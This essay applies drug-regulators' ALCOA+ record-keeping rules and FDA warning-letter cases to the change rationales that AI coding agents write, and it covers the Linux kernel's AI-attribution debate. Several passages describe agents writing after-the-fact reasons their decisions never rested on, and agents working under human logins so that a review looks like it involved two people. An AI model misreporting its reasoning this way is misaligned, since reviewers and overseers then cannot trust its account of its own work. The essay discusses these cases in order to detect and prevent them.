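# ALCOA+ data integrity principles applied to machine-written change rationales

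## What ALCOA+ asks of a record, and what a change rationale is

ALCOA+ is a list of nine qualities that medicines regulators look for in the records of drug manufacturers and laboratories. The letters stand for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, and the "+" adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. Inspectors use the list to judge whether a document is good evidence of something they did not see happen.

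An AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a test runner) can now change a program and then write the change rationale, a statement of what changed and why. The person reviewing the software did not see the work and often has little other evidence. Drug regulators face a similar problem and have spent decades working out when to trust a written account, but mostly for accounts of events and measurements, such as a weight or the time a machine started. A change rationale also contains a reason, and how much of the regulators' approach applies to reasons is an open question.

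### Why regulators judge medicines by their records

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of legally required standards for making, testing and releasing medicines. US texts call it CGMP, where the C stands for "current". Testing the finished product cannot replace these standards, because the tests use up the tablets and a firm can therefore test only a sample. *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)*, a public explainer from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the example of a firm that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million, or 0.005%. Any confidence in the other tablets has to come from knowing how the firm made them, and anyone who wasn't there has to learn that from the records.

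Under US law, a drug is "adulterated" if the methods, facilities or controls used to make it do not conform to GMP, which includes the record-keeping rules. The FDA acknowledges that such a drug may have nothing wrong with it. It may meet every specification on its label, and the agency usually advises patients to keep taking it. The firm has still broken the law, because it can no longer show that the batch was sound.

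### Where the acronym came from

Stan Woollen coined ALCOA as a memory aid in the early 1990s, when he was an official in the FDA's Office of Enforcement. In *Data Quality and the Origin of ALCOA*, Woollen (2010) recalls that he had to give many talks after 15 years as a field investigator, a job that had involved little public speaking. The acronym was easy to remember because it was also the name of an aluminium company. One day, short of space on a slide, he wrote only the acronym as a reminder to himself, and a puzzled audience member asked what the government jargon meant. As more people asked, the term became known among quality-assurance professionals.

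Woollen traces the five qualities to FDA regulations that already existed. The main one is section 58.130(e) of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR), which governs nonclinical laboratory studies. It requires staff to record data "directly, promptly, and legibly in ink", and to sign or initial each entry and date it on the day they make it. Woollen calls accuracy an "implied" element of these rules and finds the most direct reference to it in a different section, which makes a quality assurance unit responsible for seeing that the final report reflects the raw data. It seems logical to treat accuracy separately, because a reader can often see from an entry whether it is signed and dated, but has to compare it with something else to find out whether it is true.

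### The nine attributes and the law behind them

The meanings below follow PIC/S (2021), the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme's guide for inspectors of manufacturing and distribution sites. The scheme is an association of national inspectorates. The laboratory examples are made up.

| Attribute | What it asks | Laboratory example | US rule (21 CFR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable | A reader can tell which person or computer system did the work, and when | Each analyst logs in to the balance with a personal account | 211.101(d), 211.122, 211.186, 211.188(b)(11) |
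| Legible | A reader can make out the entry and understand it | A wrong weight has one line through it, and the old figure still shows | 211.180(e) |
| Contemporaneous | People record the work as it happens | A technician writes down the oven temperature while looking at the dial | 211.100(b), 211.160(a) |
| Original | The first capture of the information survives, or a verified copy of it | The laboratory keeps the balance's own printout | 211.180, 211.194(a) |
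| Accurate | The record is a truthful account of the facts | The balance showed 9.8 mg and the notebook has 9.8 mg | 211.22(a), 211.68, 211.188 |
| Complete | Nothing is missing that someone would need to recreate the event | The file holds the failed test as well as the repeat that passed | 211.188, 211.194 |
| Consistent | Entries follow one order and one format | Dates run in sequence, and every sheet puts the day first | none cited |
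| Enduring | The record lasts as long as anyone may need it | Results go into a bound notebook in ink, never onto a paper towel | 211.68(b), 211.180 |
| Available | Reviewers and inspectors can get at it in readable form | An inspector asks for a three-year-old result and the laboratory can open the file | 211.180(c) |

The right-hand column comes from the FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), a set of questions and answers for industry. A footnote links each of the five original letters to sections of part 211, the GMP rules for finished medicines, and to parallel sections of part 212, which covers drugs used in PET scans. The entries for the last four attributes come from other passages, where the agency cites rules on complete data, secure backups and access for inspectors. Consistency is part of the FDA's definition of data integrity (the completeness, consistency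 and accuracy of data) but has no section of its own.

ALCOA is not legally binding, unlike the regulations. FDA guidance uses "should" for recommendations, including its statement that data *should* be ALCOA. PIC/S likewise states that its guide is not legally enforceable, and tells inspectors to tie any deficiency to national legislation or the GMP text. An inspector who catches a technician filling in yesterday's temperatures therefore cannot cite "not contemporaneous" as an offence. The inspector instead cites section 211.100(b), which requires firms to document production work "at the time of performance", or section 211.160(a), which has the same requirement for laboratory controls.

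The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has the same expectations whether a firm uses "ALCOA" or "ALCOA+". Its *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018) says regulators added the extra four words for emphasis. European inspectors have since used "ALCOA++" in their draft revision of the EU's GMP chapter on documentation, which went out for consultation in July 2025. The tenth attribute in ALCOA++ is "traceable", according to Pharma IT, a consultancy. On 25 November 2026, Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* described the chapter and a new annex on artificial intelligence in manufacturing as still works in progress.

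The MHRA also warns that the controls that protect a record's integrity do not necessarily guarantee the quality of its data. This is a narrower view than Woollen's, who had presented ALCOA as a test of data quality. If a technician takes every sample from the top of a drum in which the active ingredient has sunk to the bottom, the records of those samples can satisfy all nine attributes and still mislead readers about the drum's contents. A rationale can fail in the same way, since an honest, prompt and complete record of someone's reasoning may be a record of bad reasoning.

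### Metadata, audit trails, originals and copies

Metadata are the data that give other data their meaning. In its guidance, the MHRA gives the example of the number 3.5, which is meaningless without the metadata showing that it is 3.5 mg of sodium chloride from batch 1234, and that J Smith entered it on 1 July 2014. The agency treats metadata as part of the original record, so a firm that keeps only the number has not kept the original record.

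The FDA defines an audit trail as a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped electronic record that lets a reviewer reconstruct how someone created, modified or deleted another record. The MHRA also applies the term to paper records and wants the trail to show the "who, what, when and why" of each action. A computer can record who, what and when by itself, from the login, the data and its clock, but the why has to come from whoever made the change, typically as a few words in a box on the screen.

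The original record is the first capture of the information, on paper or in a computer, together with whatever else a reviewer would need to reconstruct the activity. The FDA does not let analysts write results on loose paper, copy them into the notebook and throw the paper away, even if they copy correctly. A true copy is one that somebody has verified, by a dated signature or through a validated process, to have the same information as the original, including its context and structure. For example, an infrared spectrometer saves its result as a file that an analyst can reopen and reprocess. A printout of that file can't be reprocessed and may leave out the part of the spectrum where a contaminant would show, so the FDA does not accept it in place of the file.

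### When the reason is itself a required record

Most of these rules concern what happened, but in several places regulators also want to know why. High performance liquid chromatography (HPLC) is the standard example. The instrument separates a sample into its ingredients and plots each one as a peak, whose size shows how much is present. Software lets the analyst redraw the baseline under a peak and recalculate, which can make the peak look smaller or larger. The analyst may be right to redraw it because the first baseline was plainly wrong, or may be trying to get a failed batch to pass, and both cases can produce the same final number. The FDA therefore requires firms to keep every result, not only the last, and recommends that the documentation include a "change justification" for the reprocessing.

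Other requirements to give a reason are binding. Section 211.100(b) of the federal regulations (eCFR) requires a firm to record and justify any deviation from its written production procedures. Under section 211.194(b) (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012), a laboratory that modifies an established test method must record "the reason for the modification" and keep data verifying that the modified method is at least as accurate and reliable as the old one. A firm that wants to disregard a test result also needs a documented, scientifically sound justification, and the FDA expects the rejected result to stay in the batch record alongside the report that explains the rejection.

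PIC/S goes furthest, saying in its account of "contemporaneous" that a record should attest to "what was decided and why, i.e. what influenced the decision at that time". Read literally, this requires the record to state what actually influenced the decision. A sound argument that someone thought of the next day would not meet that requirement. Inspectors can check the timing of such a statement fairly well, but they have far less evidence for checking whether the stated influence was the real one. This is harder still when a machine wrote the statement.

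### The reasons that AI agents write

Drug regulations apply to software only where it runs or records regulated work. The law does not require other code to meet ALCOA+. The case for applying it anyway is that agents now write a good deal of new code, and reviewers approve much of it based on text that the same agents wrote.

The change itself is a diff, the exact lines added and removed. A commit message is the short note that a programmer or an agent attaches when saving a diff into the project's history, where it sits beside an author's name and a time. A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more such changes into a team's shared code, and reviewers generally read its description first. Commit messages and pull request descriptions do roughly the job of the justification box in a laboratory system. Both are short and written by whoever made the change, for a reader who will decide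 whether to accept it.

Agents also leave two longer kinds of text, the reasoning trace and the session log. The reasoning trace is the working a model writes out before it acts or answers. It has no obvious counterpart in a drug plant, where nobody records an analyst's thoughts. The session log is a timestamped record of everything the agent read, ran and wrote during the task. The software around the model produces it, so it is the nearest thing here to an audit trail, but it counts as secure only if neither the agent nor its user can edit it afterwards.

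An agent can state its reasons before, during and after making a change. Suppose a clinic's booking program shows appointments an hour out after the clocks change, and someone asks an agent to fix it. The agent may first write a plan to store every time in a single standard zone, because that removes the cause of the error. While working, it may find that the plan breaks an older part of the program and note that it will instead correct the times when they are displayed. When it has finished, it writes a commit message.

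The plan records a real intention that the agent later abandoned. The note was written closest in time to the choice, but it is probably buried among hundreds of other lines in the log. The commit message covers the finished change, and the agent may have written it by inferring a sensible purpose from the diff. It could plausibly write "Corrects the offset at display to keep the fix small" even if size never came into the decision. A reason composed afterwards from the result, as this one would be, is a reconstructed rationale. Some tools have a second model write the message from the diff alone, and that model has no access to the decision. Drug regulators accept entries that people make after the event if the record openly shows the delay and its cause. A commit message normally shows the time of the commit, but not whether its reason is older than that.

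## How regulators detect and punish backdated or reconstructed records

### Four ways to write something down late

Suppose an analyst weighs a sample on Monday and forgets to fill in the worksheet. On Tuesday she can make a late entry by adding the weight with Tuesday's date and a note saying that she weighed the sample on Monday and why she is recording it late. If she filled in the sheet on Monday but copied the weight wrongly, she can make a correction by striking out the wrong figure and writing the right one next to it. If the sheet has disappeared, she might calculate the weight from the final test result and fill in a new sheet, which is a reconstructed record. She is backdating if she writes any of these on Tuesday and dates it Monday.

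Regulators allow late entries and corrections because a reader can see what happened and when. A reconstructed record can also be honest if a label explains where the figures came from. It is weaker evidence than the original, though, because a weight reconstructed from a result can't independently support that result. Without the label, readers would take the reconstruction for the lost original, so it is a false record even if the weight is correct.

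The detailed rules are mostly about corrections. Under PIC/S's *Good Practices for Data Management and Integrity in Regulated GMP/GDP Environments* (2021), a guide for inspectors, staff should cross out the old entry with a single line, initial and date the change, and record the reason where appropriate. If the entry is critical, somebody should also verify the reason, and inspectors should look for evidence that supports it. They check that the old entry is still readable, and they do not accept correction fluid or overwriting. The World Health Organization's *Guideline on data integrity* (2021) similarly calls for a documented reason, a readable original entry, and a signed and dated correction.

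The WHO guideline has no clause specifically on late entries. The closest example, in its appendix, is an analyst who leaves the date off a weighing worksheet when the balance's printout and logbook both show it. The WHO rates this as a low risk because the information survives elsewhere, the lapse is rare and a reviewer would easily spot it. The firm must still find out why the analyst omitted the date and prevent a recurrence. The same omission would be more serious without a printout, so the seriousness of a gap depends a good deal on whether an independent source can fill it.

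Both bodies also accept one kind of late signature. When an operator in a sterile area cannot stop to write without endangering the product, a second person, the scribe, records the work as it happens and names both of them in the record. The operator countersigns afterwards. PIC/S treats this as exceptional and expects a written procedure for it. It also expects staff to cross out, sign and date any box they leave empty, so that nobody can fill it in later.

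By these definitions, a commit message that an agent writes from the finished diff is closest to an unlabelled reconstruction. It is not backdated, because its timestamp is normally correct.

### The Tentamus case

Tentamus India is a contract testing laboratory in Hyderabad whose results drug companies rely on for decisions about quality. The FDA inspected it from 14 to 22 August 2025 and reported its findings in *Tentamus India Private Limited* (2026), a warning letter dated 3 March.

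As the inspection began, the investigator saw Tentamus trying to remove two large garbage bags of torn analytical records, including chromatography results and spreadsheets from a method validation, which is a study to show that a test method works. The official file for that study held only handwritten values, and the original data were in the bags. Tentamus's own procedure prohibited staff from destroying records or printouts because of errors. Staff also recorded results, method changes and descriptions of deviations in personal diaries, and the firm had no procedure to control or retain them.

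On 14 August the investigator saw the laboratory manager signing reconciliation records for spectrometry analyses and dating them 6 March 2025, more than five months earlier. The inspection also turned up five otherwise blank preventive maintenance forms, already signed in the "Performed by" section and dated 9 January 2025. Anyone who filled one in later would have created a maintenance record that appeared to date from January.

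The laboratory also changed a result to a passing one and could not show the investigator any investigation or document to justify the change. In September 2023 it reported that a sample had too many microbes to count. It then issued revised reports on 30 September and 3 November with a passing count for the same sample and test date. The firm later explained that its customer had told it not to investigate such results because the testing was "for informational purposes only". The FDA replied that an agreement with a client does not remove the laboratory's duty to investigate.

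The FDA cited the backdated signatures under the requirement to document laboratory controls at the time of performance, and noted that several earlier inspections had found the same fault. It did not allege that the spectrometry results behind the signatures were wrong.

In its reply, Tentamus reported that it had suspended the supervisor whom the investigator saw backdating. It also promised to retrain staff and have a third party review how far the backdating went. The FDA found this response inadequate because the firm had not committed to assessing documentation faults across the whole company, or their effect on the data it had already given to drug manufacturers. The firm also had not identified a root cause or proposed changes to how its staff handled data in general.

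Tentamus also argued that the documents in the bags were unrelated to drugs for the US market. The FDA rejected this because the laboratory used the same procedures, equipment and practices for everything it tested. If staff tore up data for one country's products, the agency had no reason to think they handled data for another's differently.

### How inspectors find out

At Tentamus the investigator saw the backdating happen, which inspectors cannot count on. A signature written in August and dated March looks the same as one written in March, but inspectors can compare the record with something its author did not write.

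Regulators often compare written records with a machine's own log. The FDA's *Apollo Health And Beauty Care, Inc* (2019), a warning letter to an Ontario contract manufacturer of over-the-counter medicines, describes one such comparison. While reviewing the firm's inquiry into a batch that had failed a test, the investigator compared operators' manual entries with data from the human-machine interface, the control panel used to run the equipment. An operator had recorded carrying out a processing step at a time when, according to the panel's data, the equipment for that step was not running. The investigator found several such mismatches, and the firm's quality unit (the group that approves or rejects records and batches) acknowledged that operators had not performed the step as the batch record described.

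Apollo offered to pick batch records at random, compare them with the panel data and investigate any differences. The FDA considered this inadequate as well, because the firm had not committed to finding the full extent of the problem, established its cause or assessed products it had already shipped. According to the Pink Sheet's *Human-Machine Interface Ratted On Apollo Workers Who Fibbed Batch Data*, a trade-press report on the letter, the agency was adapting one of its methods for checking laboratory data to the production floor.

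A machine log is reliable only if its clock is accurate and access to it is controlled. Under the WHO guideline, firms should therefore restrict who can change a system's dates, times and time zones, and have an official time source near the work. Logs can also have gaps. The FDA's *Ava Inc* (2026), a warning letter to a manufacturer in Illinois, describes an infrared spectrometer whose audit trail showed no activity from 23 to 30 September 2025, although the firm's usage log and test records showed staff testing drugs on it in that period. Either the tests did not take place as recorded or the audit trail had failed. An analyst told the investigators that the system often crashed, which makes the second explanation plausible. The FDA did not settle the question in its letter, but it cited the firm for incomplete data and later objected that Ava had not properly analysed the effect of past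 crashes.

Reading the audit trail works best for finding deletions and repeated attempts. In its guidance, the FDA compares this to looking at the cross-outs on a paper record, and recommends that the people who review a record also review its audit trail, just as often. PIC/S expects the trail to keep every old value beside the new one and to stay switched on. If an administrator can turn it off, the system should automatically record when that happens. Reviewers should also be suspicious of times that are too neat. For example, PIC/S says that if four raw materials go into a mixing vessel and their order matters, the system should time-stamp each addition separately, and a single entry at the end may not be acceptable.

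At Ava, the quality unit had no written procedure for reviewing audit trails. Investigators found deleted test sequences in a computer's recycle bin, a shared username on one set of instruments, and analysts who could modify and delete data. They also found chromatograms from "trial injections", in which an analyst ran part of a real sample before the official test. After one trial gave a result outside the specification, the analyst ran a second trial, then repeated the test from another position in the instrument and reported the passing result. The laboratory notebook had no record of preparing the samples that failed. The firm's written procedure described trial injections as being for information only and not part of the raw data. The FDA found this particularly concerning because the procedure in effect directed staff to break the rules.

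For paper records, the equivalent safeguard is to control the blank forms. Someone who can photocopy an empty worksheet can replace a sheet showing an unwanted result with a newly filled-in one, and the file will look complete. The quality unit therefore gives each blank form a unique number, records its issue in a register, and counts the forms back in after the work. If it issued forms 1 to 40 and form 23 is missing, someone has to explain where it went. A technician who spoils a form has to hand it in with a written justification before getting another. The FDA suggests bound notebooks with numbered pages and an official stamp for the same purpose, since they make an unofficial notebook or a missing page easy to see. Counting forms would not have caught the Tentamus manager, though, who could have put a false date on a genuine form.

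*Dabur India Limited* (2026), an FDA warning letter of 24 July, describes a substitute logbook at a factory in Silvassa, India, which the agency inspected in January. The investigator asked for the usage logbook of a production line that, according to management, made only one product. The firm took several days to hand over a logbook, and it looked new. The investigator then found the original in the document room. It listed several over-the-counter medicines for the US market that the new version left out. According to the investigator's list of observations, known as a Form 483 (FDA, 2026), which is not a final finding by the agency, the firm created the substitute on 15 January to cover April 2024 to December 2025.

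The omissions mattered because Dabur made several products on the line and had not validated any cleaning process to stop one from contaminating the next. Dabur blamed the false logbook on poor documentation controls, oversight and governance. The FDA objected that the firm was treating a systemic breakdown as a set of isolated procedural gaps.

The simplest check is to look for what the record describes, as the investigator did in the same inspection. To test a medicine for microbes, a laboratory spreads a sample on a plate of growth medium, keeps it warm in an incubator and counts the colonies. Dabur's notebooks listed plates as incubating that were not in the incubators, and no document explained where they were. Its records for finished products reported zero colonies on every plate, and the firm had not reported a failed microbiological test in five years. But on 12 January the investigator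 watched a plate reading and saw colonies on several plates, two of which had too many to count. In another test, duplicate plates had repeating patterns of numbers, which real counts are unlikely to produce.

Tentamus had found a similar problem in an internal audit on 7 July 2025, when plates listed in a logbook as being in an incubator were not there. It noted this on an unofficial form and never entered it in the system for tracking such problems. Investigators sometimes uncover false records by questioning staff directly. *FDA warns drugmakers for GMP and BIMO violations, records refusal*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), describes a warning letter about a microbiologist who recorded that routine samples had been collected, then admitted under questioning that nobody had taken them.

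None of these methods shows why someone acted as they did. Investigators could tell from Apollo's panel data that the equipment was off, but not whether operators had misunderstood the step, skipped it to save time or been told to skip it. Somebody has to ask them, and the FDA now routinely requests staff interviews in its warning letters. A reviewer can also question an AI agent, but its answer would be another account written after the event.

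### What happens to the firm

A drug can be legally adulterated even if nothing is wrong with it. Tentamus does not make drugs, but the FDA's letter deemed the products it had tested to be adulterated. The law also allows this conclusion when a firm delays or limits an inspection, and the FDA cited that as a second ground. Apart from the garbage bags, the firm had denied using certain audit forms, then claimed that it had last used them a year earlier. A manager told the investigator that senior management had instructed him not to share details about audits.

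For a foreign firm, the most immediate penalty is usually an import alert, under which US officials can detain or refuse its products at the border. The FDA can issue one if the products appear adulterated, and it need not send a warning letter first. It put Apollo on an import alert on 16 December 2019, a week before sending its warning letter, and Dabur on 5 June 2026, seven weeks before. Dabur had already begun a voluntary recall on 2 June, after the agency recommended that it consider removing products from the US market. The FDA can also withhold approval of new drug applications that name the firm. In Tentamus's case, the agency warned that it might refuse entry to medicines that Tentamus tests for its clients.

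A firm that wants to recover has a lot of work to do. The letters to Tentamus, Dabur and Ava contain nearly identical lists of demands:

- an investigation of the extent of the inaccuracies, covering omissions, alterations, deletions, destroyed records and records that staff did not complete at the time;
- interviews with current and former employees, preferably by a qualified third party;
- a retrospective evaluation of the lapses, which the FDA again recommends giving to outside experts;
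- an assessment of the risk to patients from drugs already released;
- a statement of whether the people responsible can still influence the firm's data;
- a commitment to annual audits by a qualified consultant for at least two years after the repairs are complete.

Each letter also includes demands specific to the case. Tentamus has to list all method validations since 2022 and have a third party assess them. Ava has to commission an independent review of its trial injections from the last five years.

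PIC/S normally classifies fraud or falsification of data as a "critical" deficiency, the same grade as a practice that could harm patients, but inspectors may take the scale and effect of the fault into account. Altering results that already met the specification to make a trend look better may be a "major" deficiency. One employee manipulating unimportant data in an otherwise sound system may fall into the lowest grade. PIC/S also asks regulators to react in proportion when a firm under investigation reports further failures of its own, because a harsh reaction would discourage others from reporting.

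### How common the problem is

Certainty Software, a software vendor citing Pharmaceutical Online, reports that drug warning letters rose 59%, from 190 in the US government's 2024 fiscal year to 303 in fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025. Letters have continued in 2026, including one in April about the misuse of AI in drug records.

Certainty Software reports that 15% of letters in fiscal 2025 involved data integrity. That would be about 45 letters if the percentage covers all 303, but it may be based on a smaller set. Another figure on the same page, for failures to test the identity of ingredients, is based on a check of only 85 letters.

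The share also depends on whether letters are counted by regulation or by subject, because no single regulation covers data integrity. The main finding against Apollo, for instance, comes under a rule about checking and calibrating equipment, and the false logbook at Dabur comes under a rule about the authority of the quality unit. A count of only the letters citing the rules on contemporaneous records would miss both. I would therefore treat 15% as a rough figure, and probably a low one if the count relied on citations.

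### Why one false record casts doubt on the others

Regulators may question years of data because one manager misdated some signatures, and part of the justification is statistical. Suppose an inspector reads 50 of a laboratory's 10,000 records at random. If only one record is false, the inspector has a 1 in 200 chance of finding it. If 200 are false, the chance of finding at least one is about 64%. An inspector who finds a false record should therefore suspect that there are many more. Real inspectors choose records that look likely to be wrong, which weakens the inference, but they still read only a small part of what a firm holds.

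False records are also hard to tell from true ones. A signature and a date are good evidence only if people write them honestly, and the Tentamus manager's false date would have looked normal in the file. The quality unit's approval does not help much either, because in these cases the unit had missed the problem. The FDA told Dabur that without reliable data, a quality unit cannot do its job of deciding whether a batch is fit to sell.

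PIC/S distinguishes between dishonesty by a single employee and a failure across the whole organisation. The regulator cannot know at the outset which it is dealing with. The interviews and retrospective reviews are a way to find out, and the firm has to pay for them because it created the doubt.

The objection is weaker for AI agents. Tentamus could suspend a supervisor and still have other staff whose work might be sound. If an agent invents a reason in one commit message, the same model may well have written most of the project's other messages, which are all open to the same doubt. A team would have to check a sample of them against other evidence to learn how often the model invents reasons.

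Firms can regain a regulator's trust, but it takes time. The FDA sent Apollo a closeout letter on 22 July 2022 after evaluating its corrective actions, two years and seven months after the firm received its warning letter (*Apollo Health And Beauty Care, Inc*, 2022).

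## Attributable: who made the change and who wrote the reason

When a firm finds that an analyst has been inventing results, it has to review that analyst's other work, which it can only do if its records show who did what. Investigators also need to know whom to interview. For both purposes, each record must identify one person, or one instrument if a machine produced the data.

Suppose three chemists log in to their laboratory's software as "lab1". The audit trail may show that lab1 deleted a result at 16:10, but the firm can't tell which chemist did it. For this reason the FDA holds that a system with shared logins does not conform to GMP if those logins can change data. It accepts a shared account that only lets people view records, but a chemist can't use that account to approve a colleague's result, because the review must also be traceable to an individual. In *Good Manufacturing Practice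 (GMP) data integrity* (2015), a post on the MHRA inspectorate's blog, an inspector likewise says that staff may use an alias only if they use it consistently and it belongs to one person.

The MHRA wants the metadata for automatically generated data to lead back to the data's original source. The FDA's examples of metadata include both a user ID and an instrument ID. An AI agent needs both kinds of entry because, like an instrument, it turns inputs into outputs and cannot take responsibility for them, but it also makes choices that a laboratory would leave to an analyst.

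### What the scribe rule allows

The scribe rule described earlier covers more than sterile work. The MHRA also gives the examples of a necropsy (the dissection of a dead laboratory animal) and an operator who has difficulty writing because of language or literacy. The same conditions apply in each case: the scribe writes as the work happens, the record names both people, and the operator countersigns where possible.

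The rule works because a scribe can see what the operator does. A scribe watching through a window can record that the operator replaced a needle at 10:42, but the operator has to tell them why. A scribe who writes down a likely reason without asking is guessing, even if the operator later signs the page.

### Four ways to divide the work

The simplest arrangement is for one agent to make the change and write the message in the same session, much as an analyst fills in their own notebook. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, says an assistant should preferably write a bug fix in the session in which it found the bug, because its earlier reasoning is still in its context, the text the model can currently read. But crediting one agent with both the change and the message can obscure how much of the work it had access to when it wrote the message. In a long task, the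 software may replace early parts of the session with a summary, or the agent may hand pieces of the job to other copies of the model. The agent's message then covers decisions it knows about only second-hand, and a reader can't tell which ones.

If a second model writes the message from the finished diff and the commit names only the first agent, readers will take the second model's guess for the first one's account. This fails every condition of the scribe rule, because the record doesn't name the scribe, the scribe writes the message afterwards, and the first agent never sees it. It would help to name both models and have the second follow the session as it runs. A team could also show the first agent the draft, but that would be weaker than a human countersignature, because a model may well accept any plausible reason for its own change. It would be safer for the second model to quote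 the reason the first one wrote when it made the choice, or to write "no reason recorded" if there is none.

A person may also submit an agent's text under their own name. This is like a supervisor signing the "performed by" box for a test that a technician carried out, which is wrong even if the supervisor checked every figure. A reviewer who asks "why did you do it this way?" may then be asking someone who never considered the alternatives. That person can paste the question into the agent and paste back its answer without the reviewer knowing.

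The most serious case is an agent that works under a person's credentials, which amounts to a shared login. The logs will show that the developer ran the tests, wrote the message and merged the change, even if the agent did all three. If one developer's agent proposes a change from her account and another agent approves it from a colleague's, the history will show a review by two people, though neither has read the code. Teams can avoid this by giving each agent its own account, with only the permissions it needs and a link to the person who started it. The FDA recommends that firms assign administrator rights to people who are not responsible for a record's content, which is also a reason not to give an agent's account control of its own session log.

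### What identifies a machine author

An investigator who wants to question an analyst mainly needs a name. A model's name is much less useful, because thousands of copies may be running at once and a copy normally retains nothing of a session after it ends. To question the author, somebody has to load the session back into the same model. To re-run the work, they need everything that went into it:

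- the model and its exact version, because another version may choose differently;
- the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the tool's maker or the team puts ahead of every task;
- the instructions for this task, including any project files of conventions that the agent read;
- the tools the agent had, since an agent with no test runner can't have chosen a fix because the tests passed;
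- a session identifier, which leads to the log and separates this run from others by the same model;
- the person who started the run, who is the only one on this list able to take responsibility for it.

Models usually pick their words partly at random, so one re-run may not give the same result, but a team can repeat the task many times. In the clinic's booking program, for example, the agent fixed the clock error by correcting times at display. If it chooses that fix in 19 runs out of 20, the choice probably follows from its inputs. If it does so in only 4, chance may have played a large part. Investigators cannot repeat a task this way with a human analyst, who remembers the first attempt.

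Providers can update a model without changing its name. If a provider updates a model in April, someone who re-runs a February task in May is testing a different model and may wrongly conclude that the original account was false. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, outsiders can't re-run the task on it. The maker of a coding tool can also change its system prompt while the model stays the same. The model's name alone therefore doesn't identify the model version or system prompt behind a rationale.

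The software around the model should fill in details such as the model's version, because the model can be wrong about them. Laboratory instruments already work this way when they print their serial number on each result.

### Authorship lines and the Linux kernel

Git, which most software teams use to store the history of their code, has two name fields for each commit. The author wrote the change and the committer added it to the history. Anyone can set either field to any name, and no field records who wrote the message. Teams therefore put extra names in lines at the end of the message, such as "Co-authored-by". Some coding agents add a line naming themselves, which the user can delete.

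The Linux kernel's developers have argued publicly since late 2025 over how patches should disclose the use of AI tools. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the developer Sasha Levin pressed for an agreed position at the 2025 Maintainers Summit. The maintainers agreed that a human is accountable for every patch and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin undertook to write this down but did not commit to enforcing it. The rules, released with Linux 7.0, bar agents from adding "Signed-off-by", the line in which a contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement about their right to submit the code. Only a human can certify this, and that person takes full responsibility for the contribution. The original documentation also asked for an "Assisted-by" line giving the agent's name and the specific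 model version.

This separates the agent that helped from the person who is responsible for the result, as drug records separate the analyst from the reviewer. But the line covers the patch as a whole, so a developer would add the same line whether a model wrote only the code or only the explanation.

In July 2026 the developer Christian Brauner asked why the project needed the model's name, in a mailing-list thread titled *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons. If a court ruling on copyright went against a particular model, or a model proved prone to certain security flaws, the project could find the commits that model had touched. Corbet would not predict whether either reason would ever prove useful. Attribution is useful to a drug inspector for the same reasons, since the inspector has to find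 the other records a suspect author produced.

On 22 July, Corbet put forward Brauner's patch, which cut the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", for large language model. The stated reason was that model names gave proprietary software companies free advertising and added little or no useful information. Theodore Ts'o also pointed out, in an exchange quoted by Carvalho Chehab (2026), that some developers may be using unreleased products whose names are not public. The shorter line is easier to comply with, but it defeats both of the purposes Corbet recalled. If one model turned out to be unreliable, the project would have to check every AI-assisted commit.

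Several developers cared more about what the model had done. Brauner (2026) quotes a suggestion for notes ranging from "translate commit message" to an admission that the model did everything and the submitter does not understand the patch. Konstantin Ryabitsev reported that it was easy to teach an agent to add notes such as "[design, codegen, tests]". Such notes could also record who wrote the stated reason, if teams added a word for it. Another participant asked how much help should require the line, since the rules did not distinguish a patch a model wrote in one attempt from one its submitter had carefully reviewed.

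### How much AI work goes unmarked

Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports the best available count. Of the 18,533 non-merge commits in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh release candidate, about 10%, or roughly 1,850, had an Assisted-by line. Developers believe AI use is much wider. Some contributors do not know about the requirement, and others omit the line on purpose. Corbet had also heard from at least one maintainer who removed the lines before applying patches, so the count misses some that contributors did add.

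The share of AI-assisted commits that go unmarked depends on how many commits AI helped with, which nobody knows. If AI helped with 30% of the commits, two thirds of those have no line marking its help, and if it helped with 60%, five sixths have none. The project can't find the true figure by counting, because unmarked AI commits look like any others in the history.

In July, Jeff Layton argued for removing the requirement because not everyone followed it and its purpose was unclear (quoted in Pinchart, 2026). Levin also proposed removing it in October. Laurent Pinchart replied that developers still needed clear expectations about AI use, even if some ignored them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, objected to restrictions on tools and argued that what matters is whether developers understand their code.

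Torvalds's test works well for deciding whether to accept a patch, since a developer who understands the patch can defend it on its merits. It works less well for the explanation, which stays in the history, where later readers will take it as the developer's reasoning at the time. The low count also only partly supports Levin. Although a missing line is poor evidence that a person worked alone, contributors have little reason to claim AI help falsely, so a line that is present is fairly good evidence of it. Removing the requirement loses that evidence for well over a thousand commits per release.

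*Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reported on 15 October that the project had dropped its requirement for AI tags, though Linuxiac noted a day later that the change was not yet merged. By November the kernel's rules no longer had a section on attribution, which suggests that the change has since been merged. The ban on agents signing off remains. *Corporate Linux* (LPAR, 2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report by the news site LWN that maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but want this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Git does not store that email with the commits, so a reader of the history would have to find it in the mailing-list archive. The FDA, by contrast, expects firms to preserve the link between data and their metadata. *Debian developers rejected an LLM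 ban and left disclosure voluntary* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Debian, a widely used version of Linux, chose a policy in August 2026 that encourages disclosure without requiring it.

### Signed commits and agent identity

Anyone can type a false name into a commit, but a cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. It lets readers check that someone holding a particular private key signed exactly this content. The FDA accepts electronic signatures in place of handwritten ones on similar grounds, if the firm can identify the specific person who signed.

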